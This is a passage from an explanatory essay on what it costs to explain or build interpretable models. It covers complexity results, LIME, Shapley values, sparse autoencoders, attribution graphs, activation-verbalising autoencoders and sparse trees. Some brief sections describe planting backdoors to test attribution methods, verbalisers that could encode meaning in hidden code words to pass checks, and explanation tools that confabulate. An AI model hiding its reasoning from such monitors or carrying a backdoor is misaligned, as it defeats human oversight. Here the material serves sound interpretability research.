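Detecting inputs that never matter is an exception. For splines, it is easier with continuous inputs than with yes-or-no ones. The card with weights 3, 3, 3 and 1 shows why. If each entry could take any value from 0 to 1, the first three could add up to 4.5, and the guarantor would make a difference after all. Bassan and colleagues proved that when inputs are continuous, an input is redundant only if its curve is zero everywhere.

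They suggest two small changes to a model that make it easier to explain. Developers can sort inputs into a limited number of bands, as many already do, or round the model's weights, which makes counting feasible when the inputs are also banded.

Combining whole models can be worse. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, in which several models vote, and found that two linear models are enough to make all the questions they examined intractable. This could happen if one model accepts when a score is at least 5 and the other accepts when it is at most 5. An ensemble that needs both votes then accepts only scores of exactly 5, and finding weights that add up to an exact total is the subset-sum problem again.

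Explanation gets harder more gradually when trees are combined. Three trees with 50 endpoints each have at most 125,000 combinations of endpoints, which a computer can check. Bassan and colleagues proved that several kinds of explanation can be computed quickly for a small number of trees, but not for a large number, even if every tree is tiny. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' claim that combining trees destroys every kind of transparency would therefore be true of several hundred trees, but for three it depends on what someone wants to know.

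### Circuits

The questions so far concern a model's inputs and outputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the neurons inside a multilayer network. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output after the rest of the network is removed. Researchers want small ones, since the entire network is trivially a sufficient circuit.

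Deciding whether there is a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to work on all inputs. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues reached similar results for finding a small set of neurons that changes the output when removed, fixed at a chosen value, or patched with activations from another input.

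Some questions about the inside of a network are easy to answer. A program can quickly find all the neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another. The lender could check every neuron for a response to pregnancy in a fixed collection of bank statements, though that wouldn't settle the worst-case question in Hubinger's tech tree.

Adolfi and colleagues also propose a more modest target, a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to change that output, but it may also contain any number of useless neurons. One way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back.

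They think this explains some mixed results in practice. A well-known automated method goes through a model's components one at a time and removes each one that has little effect on behaviour. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why some circuits contain unnecessary parts, or match the model on the researchers' test inputs but not on other inputs.

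### What worst-case results leave out

All these results describe the worst case. A problem counts as hard if no method is fast on every model of a given type, even if the problem is easy for most models that people train. Barceló and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work and suggest looking for features of real models that predict the difficulty better.

A program can translate the NP-complete circuit problems into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Existing solvers often do well on this problem in practice, even though its worst case is hard. To find a neural network's minimal globally sufficient set, a program needs only about one call to a network-verification tool for each of the network's inputs, although each call may be slow.

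Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful about circuits. They accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they say the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often disagree with each other or find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is not very strong, because the methods might do badly for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problem.

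Complexity classes describe how the computation needed to answer a question about a model grows with the model's size, so they are a poor guide to any particular model. If the ten inputs of the 37-parameter network are yes-or-no facts, a computer can answer any of Barceló and colleagues' questions by trying all 1,024 possible cases. Lipton's comparison between a deep tree and a compact network is therefore compatible with their finding that trees as a class are easier to explain.

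The theory also doesn't measure whether a person would understand the answer. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most other definitions refer to people. Renaming the broker's factors wouldn't change any of these results, though it would matter a great deal to an applicant. For the lender's model with 1,000 named inputs, a program could almost instantly find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a rejection, but that set might contain 400 inputs.

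## What it costs to explain a model after training

To explain a model that is already trained, a lender needs computing time and someone to check whether the explanation is true. Some methods also require the model's weights, which the lender may prefer to keep secret. The lender can't estimate these requirements from complexity classes.

### Local surrogates

The least demanding methods only require running the model. For example, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in 2016, explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs for similar inputs.

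Suppose the lender's network accepts an applicant only if she has a steady job (A) and a clean payment record (B), and a guarantor (C) makes no difference. The staff don't know this rule. They want to explain why the network accepted an applicant who has all three. LIME takes four steps:

1. Make altered versions of the applicant by removing some of her entries at random. With three entries there are only eight possible versions, including the original.
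2. Run the network on each version. It outputs 1 for the two versions that keep both A and B, and 0 for the other six.
3. Give each version a weight, which is lower the less it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results and report its coefficients as the importance of each entry.

If the staff count all eight versions equally, the best fit is −1/4 + A/2 + B/2, so the job and the payment record each get an importance of 1/2 and the guarantor gets 0. If they count only the versions with at most one entry missing, the best fit is −1 + A + B, so the job and the payment record each get 1.

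The second answer is right about small changes, since losing either entry would get this applicant rejected. But it predicts −1 for someone with neither entry. The first answer is a compromise over all the versions, and it predicts 3/4 for the applicant herself, when the network's output was 1. The user has to decide how large a neighbourhood to explain, because the network's outputs don't determine it.

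*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) classes LIME as a black-box method because it doesn't use the model's weights. A loan applicant's lawyer could therefore use it on a lender's secret model if the lender allowed enough queries. For images, LIME needs fewer runs of the model because it removes whole patches of similar pixels instead of single ones.

Other methods need more access to the model but less computing. A saliency map, for instance, shows how much a tiny change in each input would alter the output. Computing one takes a single backward pass through the network, but requires access to the weights.

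### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. They replace LIME's choice of neighbourhood with a fixed rule. The value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. If the inputs are added one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which the output changes when i is added, across all orders.

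For the steady job, A, the calculation has four rows:

| Already present | Share of orders | Output before A joins | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The output rises by 1 in the second and fourth rows, so A gets 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. B gets 1/2 for the same reason, and C gets 0 because adding it never changes the output. The values always add up to the difference between the output with every input present and the output with none, which here is 1.

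The rule doesn't define what it means for an input to be absent. In the table, an absent job means that the applicant has no job. Many users instead treat an absent input as unknown and average the output over the values that other applicants have. Suppose 10% of applicants have a steady job and 90% have a clean record, independently of each other. The output with nothing known is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Knowing only that the applicant has a steady job raises it to 0.9, while knowing only that the applicant has a clean record raises it to 0.1. The job's value becomes 0.855 and the record's becomes 0.055. For the same network and applicant, the split is now more than 15 to 1 instead of even.

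Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, mainly because the model has to be run on every set of inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets, so 30 inputs give 1,073,741,824. A computer that ran the model a thousand times a second would need about 12 days to explain one decision. In practice people use Kernel SHAP or a similar method, which runs the model on a random selection of sets and estimates the values from those. The estimate takes much less computation, but it can vary each time it is calculated.

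### Checking an attribution

It is easier to score how important each input is to a model than to find out whether those scores are faithful. He et al. tried the usual test, deleting the inputs that a method marks as important, on a network that looks for security vulnerabilities in code. Deleting the 20% of words that a saliency map ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72.33%. Deleting the top 20% according to integrated gradients lowered it by 72.39%, although the two methods had picked very different words. Deleting 20% of the words at random lowered it more, by 88.13%.

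By this test, choosing at random is the best explanation method, probably because of the problem Madsen and colleagues raised about models that haven't been trained on incomplete inputs.

He and his colleagues instead plant a backdoor, a small pattern in the input that makes the network give a chosen answer. They save copies of the network as it learns the backdoor. A faithful explanation method should mark more of the pattern as the network comes to rely on it. In one example with an image classifier, the correlation between how much the network relied on the pattern and how much of it the method marked was 0.979 for saliency maps and 0.607 for LIME.

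The test avoids damaged inputs, but it requires retraining the network. Testing LIME this way therefore requires full access to the model, although someone can use LIME itself without seeing the model's weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

Scores for inputs don't show what happens between the input and the output. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active features out of many candidates, are an attempt to describe this. Each feature has a direction dᵢ and, for a given activation x, a strength fᵢ that is usually zero. The autoencoder adds them up to get an approximation:

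x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using features:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty on the active features)

A larger λ gives a shorter description of each activation but a larger error. This error, x − x̂, has no label or explanation.

The penalty can also affect which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first recording debt and the second late payments, and the penalty is the total strength of the active features. Describing the activation (3, 3) with separate features for debt and late payments takes a total strength of 6. Describing it with one feature that points diagonally between them takes only about 4.2. If debt and late payments usually occur together, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning a combined feature, even if the network uses the two separately.

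*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in this objective rewards features that people can understand. A person or a language model has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. The usual test of a label is whether it predicts where the feature will be active in other text. A label that describes only something correlated with the feature can pass this test and then fail when the data change. For example, "prenatal vitamins" might pass as a label for a feature that tracks pregnancy.

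Barez and colleagues list several other known failures. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. One concept may split into several narrow features, or a general feature may fail to activate on cases that a more specific one covers instead. Retraining from a different random start can also produce different features.

Even good features take a long time to read. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern only syntax or particular words. Researchers in the company's fellowship programme tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversation turn before training the autoencoder. With 100 active features per token (a word or piece of a word), a 500-token turn produces 50,000 feature activations, while the averaged version produces 100.

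The shorter description loses some detail. A language model picked the correct turn from ten candidates 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones. But when it compared how completely the two sets described the turn, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant to show how one active feature leads to another for a single prompt, which a list of active features doesn't show. They are probably the most laborious post-hoc explanations in regular use. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic make them.

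Researchers first train a transcoder. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of one of the network's processing layers from its input. Both use only a few active features. Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Replacing the original layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model with parts that people can label.

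The replacement is far from exact. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original. The outputs then match perfectly, but only because the error terms contain everything the features don't explain. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and hold them fixed. The graph therefore doesn't show why the model moved a piece of information. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have hardly any influence, and the researchers suspect that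 it acted mainly through attention.

The finished graph has a node for each active feature and a line for each direct effect of one node on another. A short prompt can produce millions of lines. Pruning cuts the nodes about tenfold and the lines about 500-fold, but loses around 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines often remain. People then label the features and group related ones by hand. The researchers tried automating both jobs, but they found that human labels were more reliable, and no automatic grouping method was good enough.

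At this point the graph is still a hypothesis about the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tested one for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contained a step for Texas. Suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating California features instead changed the answer to "Sacramento".

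The results aren't always this clear. Ameisen and colleagues examined how the same model adds 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 made it answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

Some parts of these tests also can't fail, because the researchers hold the layers where they intervene at chosen values, so effects within those layers always agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output. Even a successful test doesn't establish that the original model takes the same steps as its replacement, because a cross-layer feature can sometimes reduce the penalty by acting directly on a later layer and skipping a step that the original performs.

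Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. For Google's smaller open models, Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computing time on Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

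The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but its transcoder takes about 18 times as much compute to train. On a machine with eight chips, training would take about a day for the smaller model and about 20 days for the larger one. Each transcoder needs to be trained only once, and researchers who study certain small models can avoid training one themselves. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write that several groups have re-implemented the method, and that a public library supports versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with up to 4 billion parameters.

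Downloading a transcoder doesn't reduce the work on each prompt, however, and much of that work produces no useful explanation. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" and that the examples they published are successes.

### Putting activations into words

Several methods from 2026 skip the labelling and grouping by having a language model describe activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the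 reconstructor do so.

Starting with two copies of the model doesn't work well, because the verbaliser has never seen an activation as input and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises the figure to between 60% and 80%. At least a fifth of the variance is still lost in the translation into English and back. Each autoencoder also covers only one layer.

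For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the share from 38% to 71%. This is less than a sixth of the chip-hours estimated for a transcoder on the 9-billion-parameter model, but it excludes the training on summaries, and a transcoder covers every layer.

The method takes a lot of computation because it generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript therefore means generating 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the computation by averaging activations over up to 256 positions before describing them. This works if the information is spread over the whole passage. Descriptions of averaged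 activations were more likely to show that a model internally represented its output as made up, as long as the window wasn't longer than the made-up passage. But they were worse at revealing a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply.

Activation oracles are a simpler alternative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a single, lightly retrained copy of the model that answers questions about an activation, such as whether the model represents the user as Russian. But the question itself may suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with a fairly minimal recipe, simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10%. The oracles also gave confident but made-up explanations of the model's behaviour.

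Natural language autoencoders also invent details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found instead that unsupported details increased with training in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen curbed the increase by training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single one.

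For a short period at the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones, which made the descriptions much more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

False details are easy to check against the text, but claims about what a model is thinking are harder. Šekrst and Geld argue that the training doesn't test whether such claims are true. It rewards a description for identifying the right activation, which the description can do without being true. Suppose the lender's verbaliser wrote "wedding list" whenever an activation encoded pregnancy. The reconstructor could learn to turn those words back into the right activation, and the false description would score as well as a true one.

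Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the information is in the meaning rather than in peculiarities of the wording. But "wedding list" would also survive translation, so the test doesn't refute Šekrst and Geld's argument. Bazzani and Mossing's results partly support that argument. After the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and about the steps in a maths problem, while the reconstructions kept improving.

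Interventions provide better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show a causal connection, but they think it remains open whether the state that changed is a plan or belief, or some other representation that affects the output in the same way.

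The researchers use the descriptions to form hypotheses and then test them by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the calculator. The researchers made an attribution graph to confirm this.

### When analysts make different choices

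An intervention can confirm that a circuit matters, but another analyst might have found a different circuit and confirmed that too. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such documents are of little use if two competent analysts with the same tool would write incompatible ones.

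The study used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a task that interpretability researchers have studied many times. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". An analyst looking for the responsible circuit has to make seven choices:

- how to score the importance of each connection
- what to put in place of a connection that is removed
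- which altered prompts to take replacement values from
- how to measure whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour
- how strict to be about that measure
- how to word the prompts
- which prompts to sample

Mahale took every option from published software and registered the plan in advance. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required standard. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short claim about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and how many parts of the network it involved.

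Two combinations picked at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, at 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour depended on early layers and involved many parts. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it depended on late layers and involved few parts. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

The disagreement between the circuits would matter less if they produced the same results in different ways. To test this, Mahale checked which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed barely more often than chance would predict from their accuracies.

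Agreeing on one choice in advance doesn't help much, but fixing the size of the circuit does:

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Wording of prompts | 72.3% |
| Replacement for removed connections | 70.1% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |

Size explains much of the contradiction between early and late layers. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same claim, which must be the one about early layers, given the totals. A circuit that size contains almost a third of the network's 32,491 connections, and few analysts would call it an explanation. Another 2,492 circuits had just 10 connections, so the headline figure partly reflects comparisons between very large circuits and tiny ones. Even analysts who agreed on the size would make different claims about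 a quarter of the time. Claims from random circuits of matching size differ 42.3% of the time, so the real circuits carry some information.

The study has other limits, most of which Mahale points out. It covers one small model and one task. The discarded combinations were unevenly spread across the four measures of success, so one measure accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits instead of 25%. The circuits consist of the network's own components, so the figures don't apply directly to attribution graphs, which use features from a transcoder. Mahale has registered a repeat on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it as of August 2026.

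Mahale proposes that providers file a claim only if at least 80% of defensible analyses support it, with a higher threshold under a stricter standard. None of the claims in the study qualified. To apply the rule, a provider would have to repeat its analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. For GPT-2 small, that meant 1,320 circuit searches instead of one.

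## What it costs to build models with understandable parts

A lender can avoid most of this work by using a model that people can read without a separate explanation. Building one takes extra computing and staff time, and sometimes reduces accuracy. The size of these drawbacks depends heavily on the data. They can be close to zero for a table with a few dozen named columns, but have so far been very large for language models.

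### Small trees

Most programs that grow decision trees are greedy. According to Cynthia Rudin in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Programs for optimal sparse trees compare whole trees instead. They look for the tree with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of endpoints

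Here λ is the extra error the developer would accept to make the tree one endpoint smaller. If λ is 0.01, another endpoint is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases.

Take the borrowers who default if they have a mortgage or a car loan but not both, with all four combinations equally common:

- A tree with no questions has one endpoint and is wrong about half the borrowers, so it scores 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51.
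- A tree that asks about one of the loans has two endpoints and is still wrong about half, so it scores 0.52.
- A tree that asks about both has four endpoints and makes no mistakes, so it scores 0.04.

A greedy program gains nothing from its first question, but one that scores whole trees finds the third tree.

The best tree is hard to find because there are so many possible trees. With ten yes-or-no questions to choose from, there are about 3.3 million ways to fill in a tree three questions deep and about 19 trillion ways to fill in one four deep. The programs save time by ruling out large groups of trees at once. For example, after finding the tree that scores 0.04, a program can skip every tree with five or more endpoints, because the size penalty alone would be at least 0.05. With such shortcuts, CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list of rules for the Florida arrest data.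 Some newer programs also use a large ensemble of trees, itself a black box, to guide the search.

Formulas like the lender's 2L + 3D − Y present a similar problem. Doctors have long used such scoring systems, with a few inputs and small whole-number weights. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is quick but tends to make the model less accurate. Rudin and her colleagues developed a program, RiskSLIM, that searches for the best whole-number weights between −10 and 10. It takes a few minutes with a moderate number of inputs. One of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months trying to build such a system by hand.

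### One curve per input

As a generalised additive model, the lender's formula would become:

score = f₁(L) + f₂(D) + f₃(Y)

The original formula gives every year in a job the same weight. The curve f₃ could instead fall steeply for the first two years and then flatten, so the second year in a job counts for more than the twelfth. The applicant can still read three values off three charts and add them up.

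A popular version is the explainable boosting machine. Its training program starts with a flat curve for each input and corrects the curves in small steps. At each step, it fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors using only one input, then adds a fraction of the result to that input's curve. It cycles through the inputs many times. This can produce thousands of trees, but because each tree uses only one input, the program can merge each input's trees into a single curve.

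In return, the lender gives up interactions between inputs. No additive model can represent the rule about mortgages and car loans. It would have to score applicants with only a mortgage or only a car loan above some threshold t, and applicants with both loans or neither at or below t. The first two scores would then add up to more than 2t, and the last two to at most 2t. But the two totals must be equal, because each pair of scores uses the same four curve values.

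Developers can work around this by adding a term for a particular pair of inputs, and people can read that term as a grid. But a model with 63 inputs has 1,953 possible pairs, and nobody would read that many grids.

### How readable models compare

Billa and colleagues compared sixteen methods of this kind on 216 real tabular datasets. The task was to predict a number in 137 of them and to answer a yes-or-no question in the other 79. The researchers kept the models small, for instance by limiting trees to a depth of six questions. Each method ran on a single processor core and had at most five minutes for its final training run.

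| Method | What people can read | Predicting a number | Predicting yes or no | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | One curve per input and at most two pairs | Best | Slightly ahead | Much longer than an ordinary tree |
| Symbolic regression | A short formula that the program finds by search | Close to the best | Not tested | The full five minutes, by design |
| Additive neural network | One curve per input | Second group | No clear rank | Longest of the methods that could stop early |
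| Optimal sparse tree | A small tree | Not tested | No clear rank | About 100 times as long as an ordinary tree |
| Ordinary decision tree | A larger tree | Lowest group | No clear rank | Among the shortest |
| Linear or logistic regression | One weight per input | Lowest group | No clear rank | Short for linear, longer for logistic |

Optimal trees had far fewer endpoints and branches than ordinary ones, but they were no more accurate and, if anything, slightly less so. The extra computing therefore only makes the model smaller. That is worthwhile for a lender that trains one model a year, since a hundred times a fraction of a second is still not long, but it might not be for a company that retrains thousands of models every night.

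Billa and colleagues also tested the models on data whose outcomes were distributed differently from those in training. When the task was to predict a number, the explainable boosting machine, symbolic regression and the additive neural network still ranked highest, while decision trees fell in the ranking.

Choosing a readable model in advance is hard for yes-or-no questions like the lender's. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the best choice from properties of each dataset, such as its size and how much the two classes overlap. Their approach worked fairly well for tasks where the model predicts a number, but hardly at all for yes-or-no questions, so the lender would have to train several kinds of model and compare them.

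### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin says there is often no significant difference in accuracy between readable models and black boxes when the data are structured and the inputs are naturally meaningful. She calls the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate a myth, but she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in areas such as computer vision.

Some of Rudin's evidence comes from a 2018 FICO competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. Her team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on these data.

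She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included repair notes and records of cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made large improvements by reading its models, noticing mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and trying again. In the end, the most accurate models were small. In a project like this, readability improves accuracy because people can see what to fix.

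These are mostly her own projects, and a team that specialises in readable models may be unusually good at building them. Her comparison with COMPAS is also weaker than it looks. She points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand, so a three-rule model that matches it hasn't necessarily matched the best machine-learning model. But she also cites other studies of reoffending in which standard and interpretable methods were about equally accurate.

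The pneumonia project is counterevidence, because its neural networks ranked patients clearly better than logistic regression did. But logistic regression may be a poor representative of readable models. In Billa and colleagues' tests, linear models were in the lowest-performing group at predicting numbers, while additive models did much better and were still decomposable. Some of the performance gap that people attribute to readability may therefore come from assuming linear relationships. Rudin similarly criticizes comparisons between a tree algorithm from 1984 and a deep network from 2018.

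Billa and colleagues included no black boxes, so their benchmark can't show how the accuracy of readable models compares with that of black boxes. They cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues (2025), which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues do find a trade-off among readable models. Adding squares and products of the inputs to a linear model makes it more accurate, but adds so many terms that people struggle to read it.

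Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. A limited set of data usually fits many different models almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. Very different algorithms often perform about the same on one dataset, which she takes as a sign of such a set. The argument seems strongest for questions like who will repay a loan, where chance plays a large part and no model can be very accurate. It is weaker for recognising a handwritten digit, where the right answer is rarely in doubt and most simple rules get it wrong.

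Rudin accepts that finding an accurate, readable model takes more computation and expertise than training a black box, and that many organisations don't have suitable staff. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. She is more pessimistic about the commercial obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if customers could read the model and apply it themselves, and she sees no remedy except regulation.

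### Where meaningful inputs come from

Readable models do well on tables partly because someone has already done much of the work. The column "late payments" exists because a clerk or a program turned a long payment history into one number that matters to lenders. A benchmark that starts with the finished table doesn't measure that effort.

Nobody has built an accurate model with understandable parts for recognizing handwritten digits. The standard MNIST collection stores each digit as 784 pixels. One way to build a readable decision tree is to calculate a few features that people understand: the image's average brightness, the amount of outline, the number of corners, and the digit's width and height. A tree three questions deep that uses these features names the digit correctly in 33% of its training images. Its questions make sense, since a very narrow digit is probably a 1 and the number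 of corners helps to distinguish a 4 from a 7.

A tree of the same depth that uses raw pixels gets 50% of both new and training images right. The readable tree needs a depth of ten to reach about 50% on its training images. Nobody can say why the pixel tree tests one pixel and not its neighbour. A person could still follow its three tests by hand, so it is simulatable but not decomposable, like the rule that uses the data broker's anonymous factors.

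Neither tree performs well, and with only eight endpoints, each can predict at most eight of the ten digits. Someone who spent a month inventing better features would probably narrow the gap. But that month would be part of the work of building the readable model, and for photographs or bank statements the work might never be finished.

For images, Rudin suggests having the network find the meaningful parts itself. Her colleagues added a layer to image classifiers that stores pieces of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new bird, the network measures how closely parts of the picture resemble its prototypes and adds up the evidence for each species. These networks were harder to train but about as accurate as the ones they were based on. The explanation is part of the calculation, so it isn't post-hoc, but it is less complete than a chart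 of an additive model. Because the network learns its own measure of similarity, a birdwatcher can see that it matched two heads but not why it scored them as similar.

### Concept bottlenecks and leaks

A concept bottleneck model goes further. One network turns the raw input into a score for each named concept, and a second, usually simpler, model makes the decision from those scores alone:

bank statements → concept scores → decision

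The lender might choose concepts such as "steady income" and "high debt". Its staff could then read the scores for an applicant, correct any that were wrong and see how the decision changed.

To train the first network, the lender needs examples with the right answer for every concept. Labelling 20 concepts in 10,000 past statements takes 200,000 judgements. The lender also has to think of every concept that matters. If it forgets one, the model should lose whatever accuracy that concept would have added.

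In practice, the model may still use information that the concepts leave out, because that information can leak through the concept scores. Developers often train the two parts together, for accuracy on both the concepts and the final decision. Suppose two applicants both have a steady income, and one is pregnant. The first network could give a steady-income score of 0.9 to the applicant who isn't pregnant and 0.8 to the one who is. Anyone reading the scores would conclude that both have a steady income. But if the second model multiplies the score by 10 and accepts totals of at least 8.5, it accepts the first applicant and rejects the second. Training may well produce this result if pregnancy helps to predict the outcomes in the lender's records, because the penalty for giving 0.8 instead of 0.9 is small.

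The lender can stop this particular leak by rounding each score to 0 or 1, so that both applicants get a 1. The model can then use only the concepts as named, and it may become less accurate. So when a bottleneck model with a short list of concepts performs as well as an unrestricted network, either the list is very good or the scores contain information beyond the named concepts.

Rounding also leaves the first network a black box. That network might classify someone as having a steady income based on the shops they use. The readable programs that Madsen and colleagues discussed have the same weakness.

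Something like leakage has also happened in language models. Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt to make neurons more readable by having large values suppress small ones. The method exponentiates the neurons' values, then multiplies each original value by its share of the exponentiated total. Two neurons with values of 4 and 1 end up with about 3.8 and 0.05. More neurons did come to stand for a single concept. But the suppressed values were small rather than zero, they still mixed many features, and a later rescaling step could amplify them again. Barez and colleagues conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the network's incentive to compress information, which they see as a reason to constrain the whole network.

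### Transformers with few connections

The best-known attempt to build language models with understandable parts comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero. If each neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

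Training works as follows:

1. The program updates all the weights, as in ordinary training.
2. In each table of weights, it keeps the ones furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. A weight that it has set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough.
3. It repeats this after every update. At first it keeps all the weights, and over the first half of training it gradually reduces the share it keeps.

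In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to study how a model does something. In each task, the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task, for example, is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They gave every neuron and channel (one of the numbers passed between layers) an on-off switch, then used a second round of training to turn off as many as possible while keeping the model's performance on the task above a set level. A part that is off stays fixed at its average value over ordinary code. The parts left on and the connections between them form the circuit.

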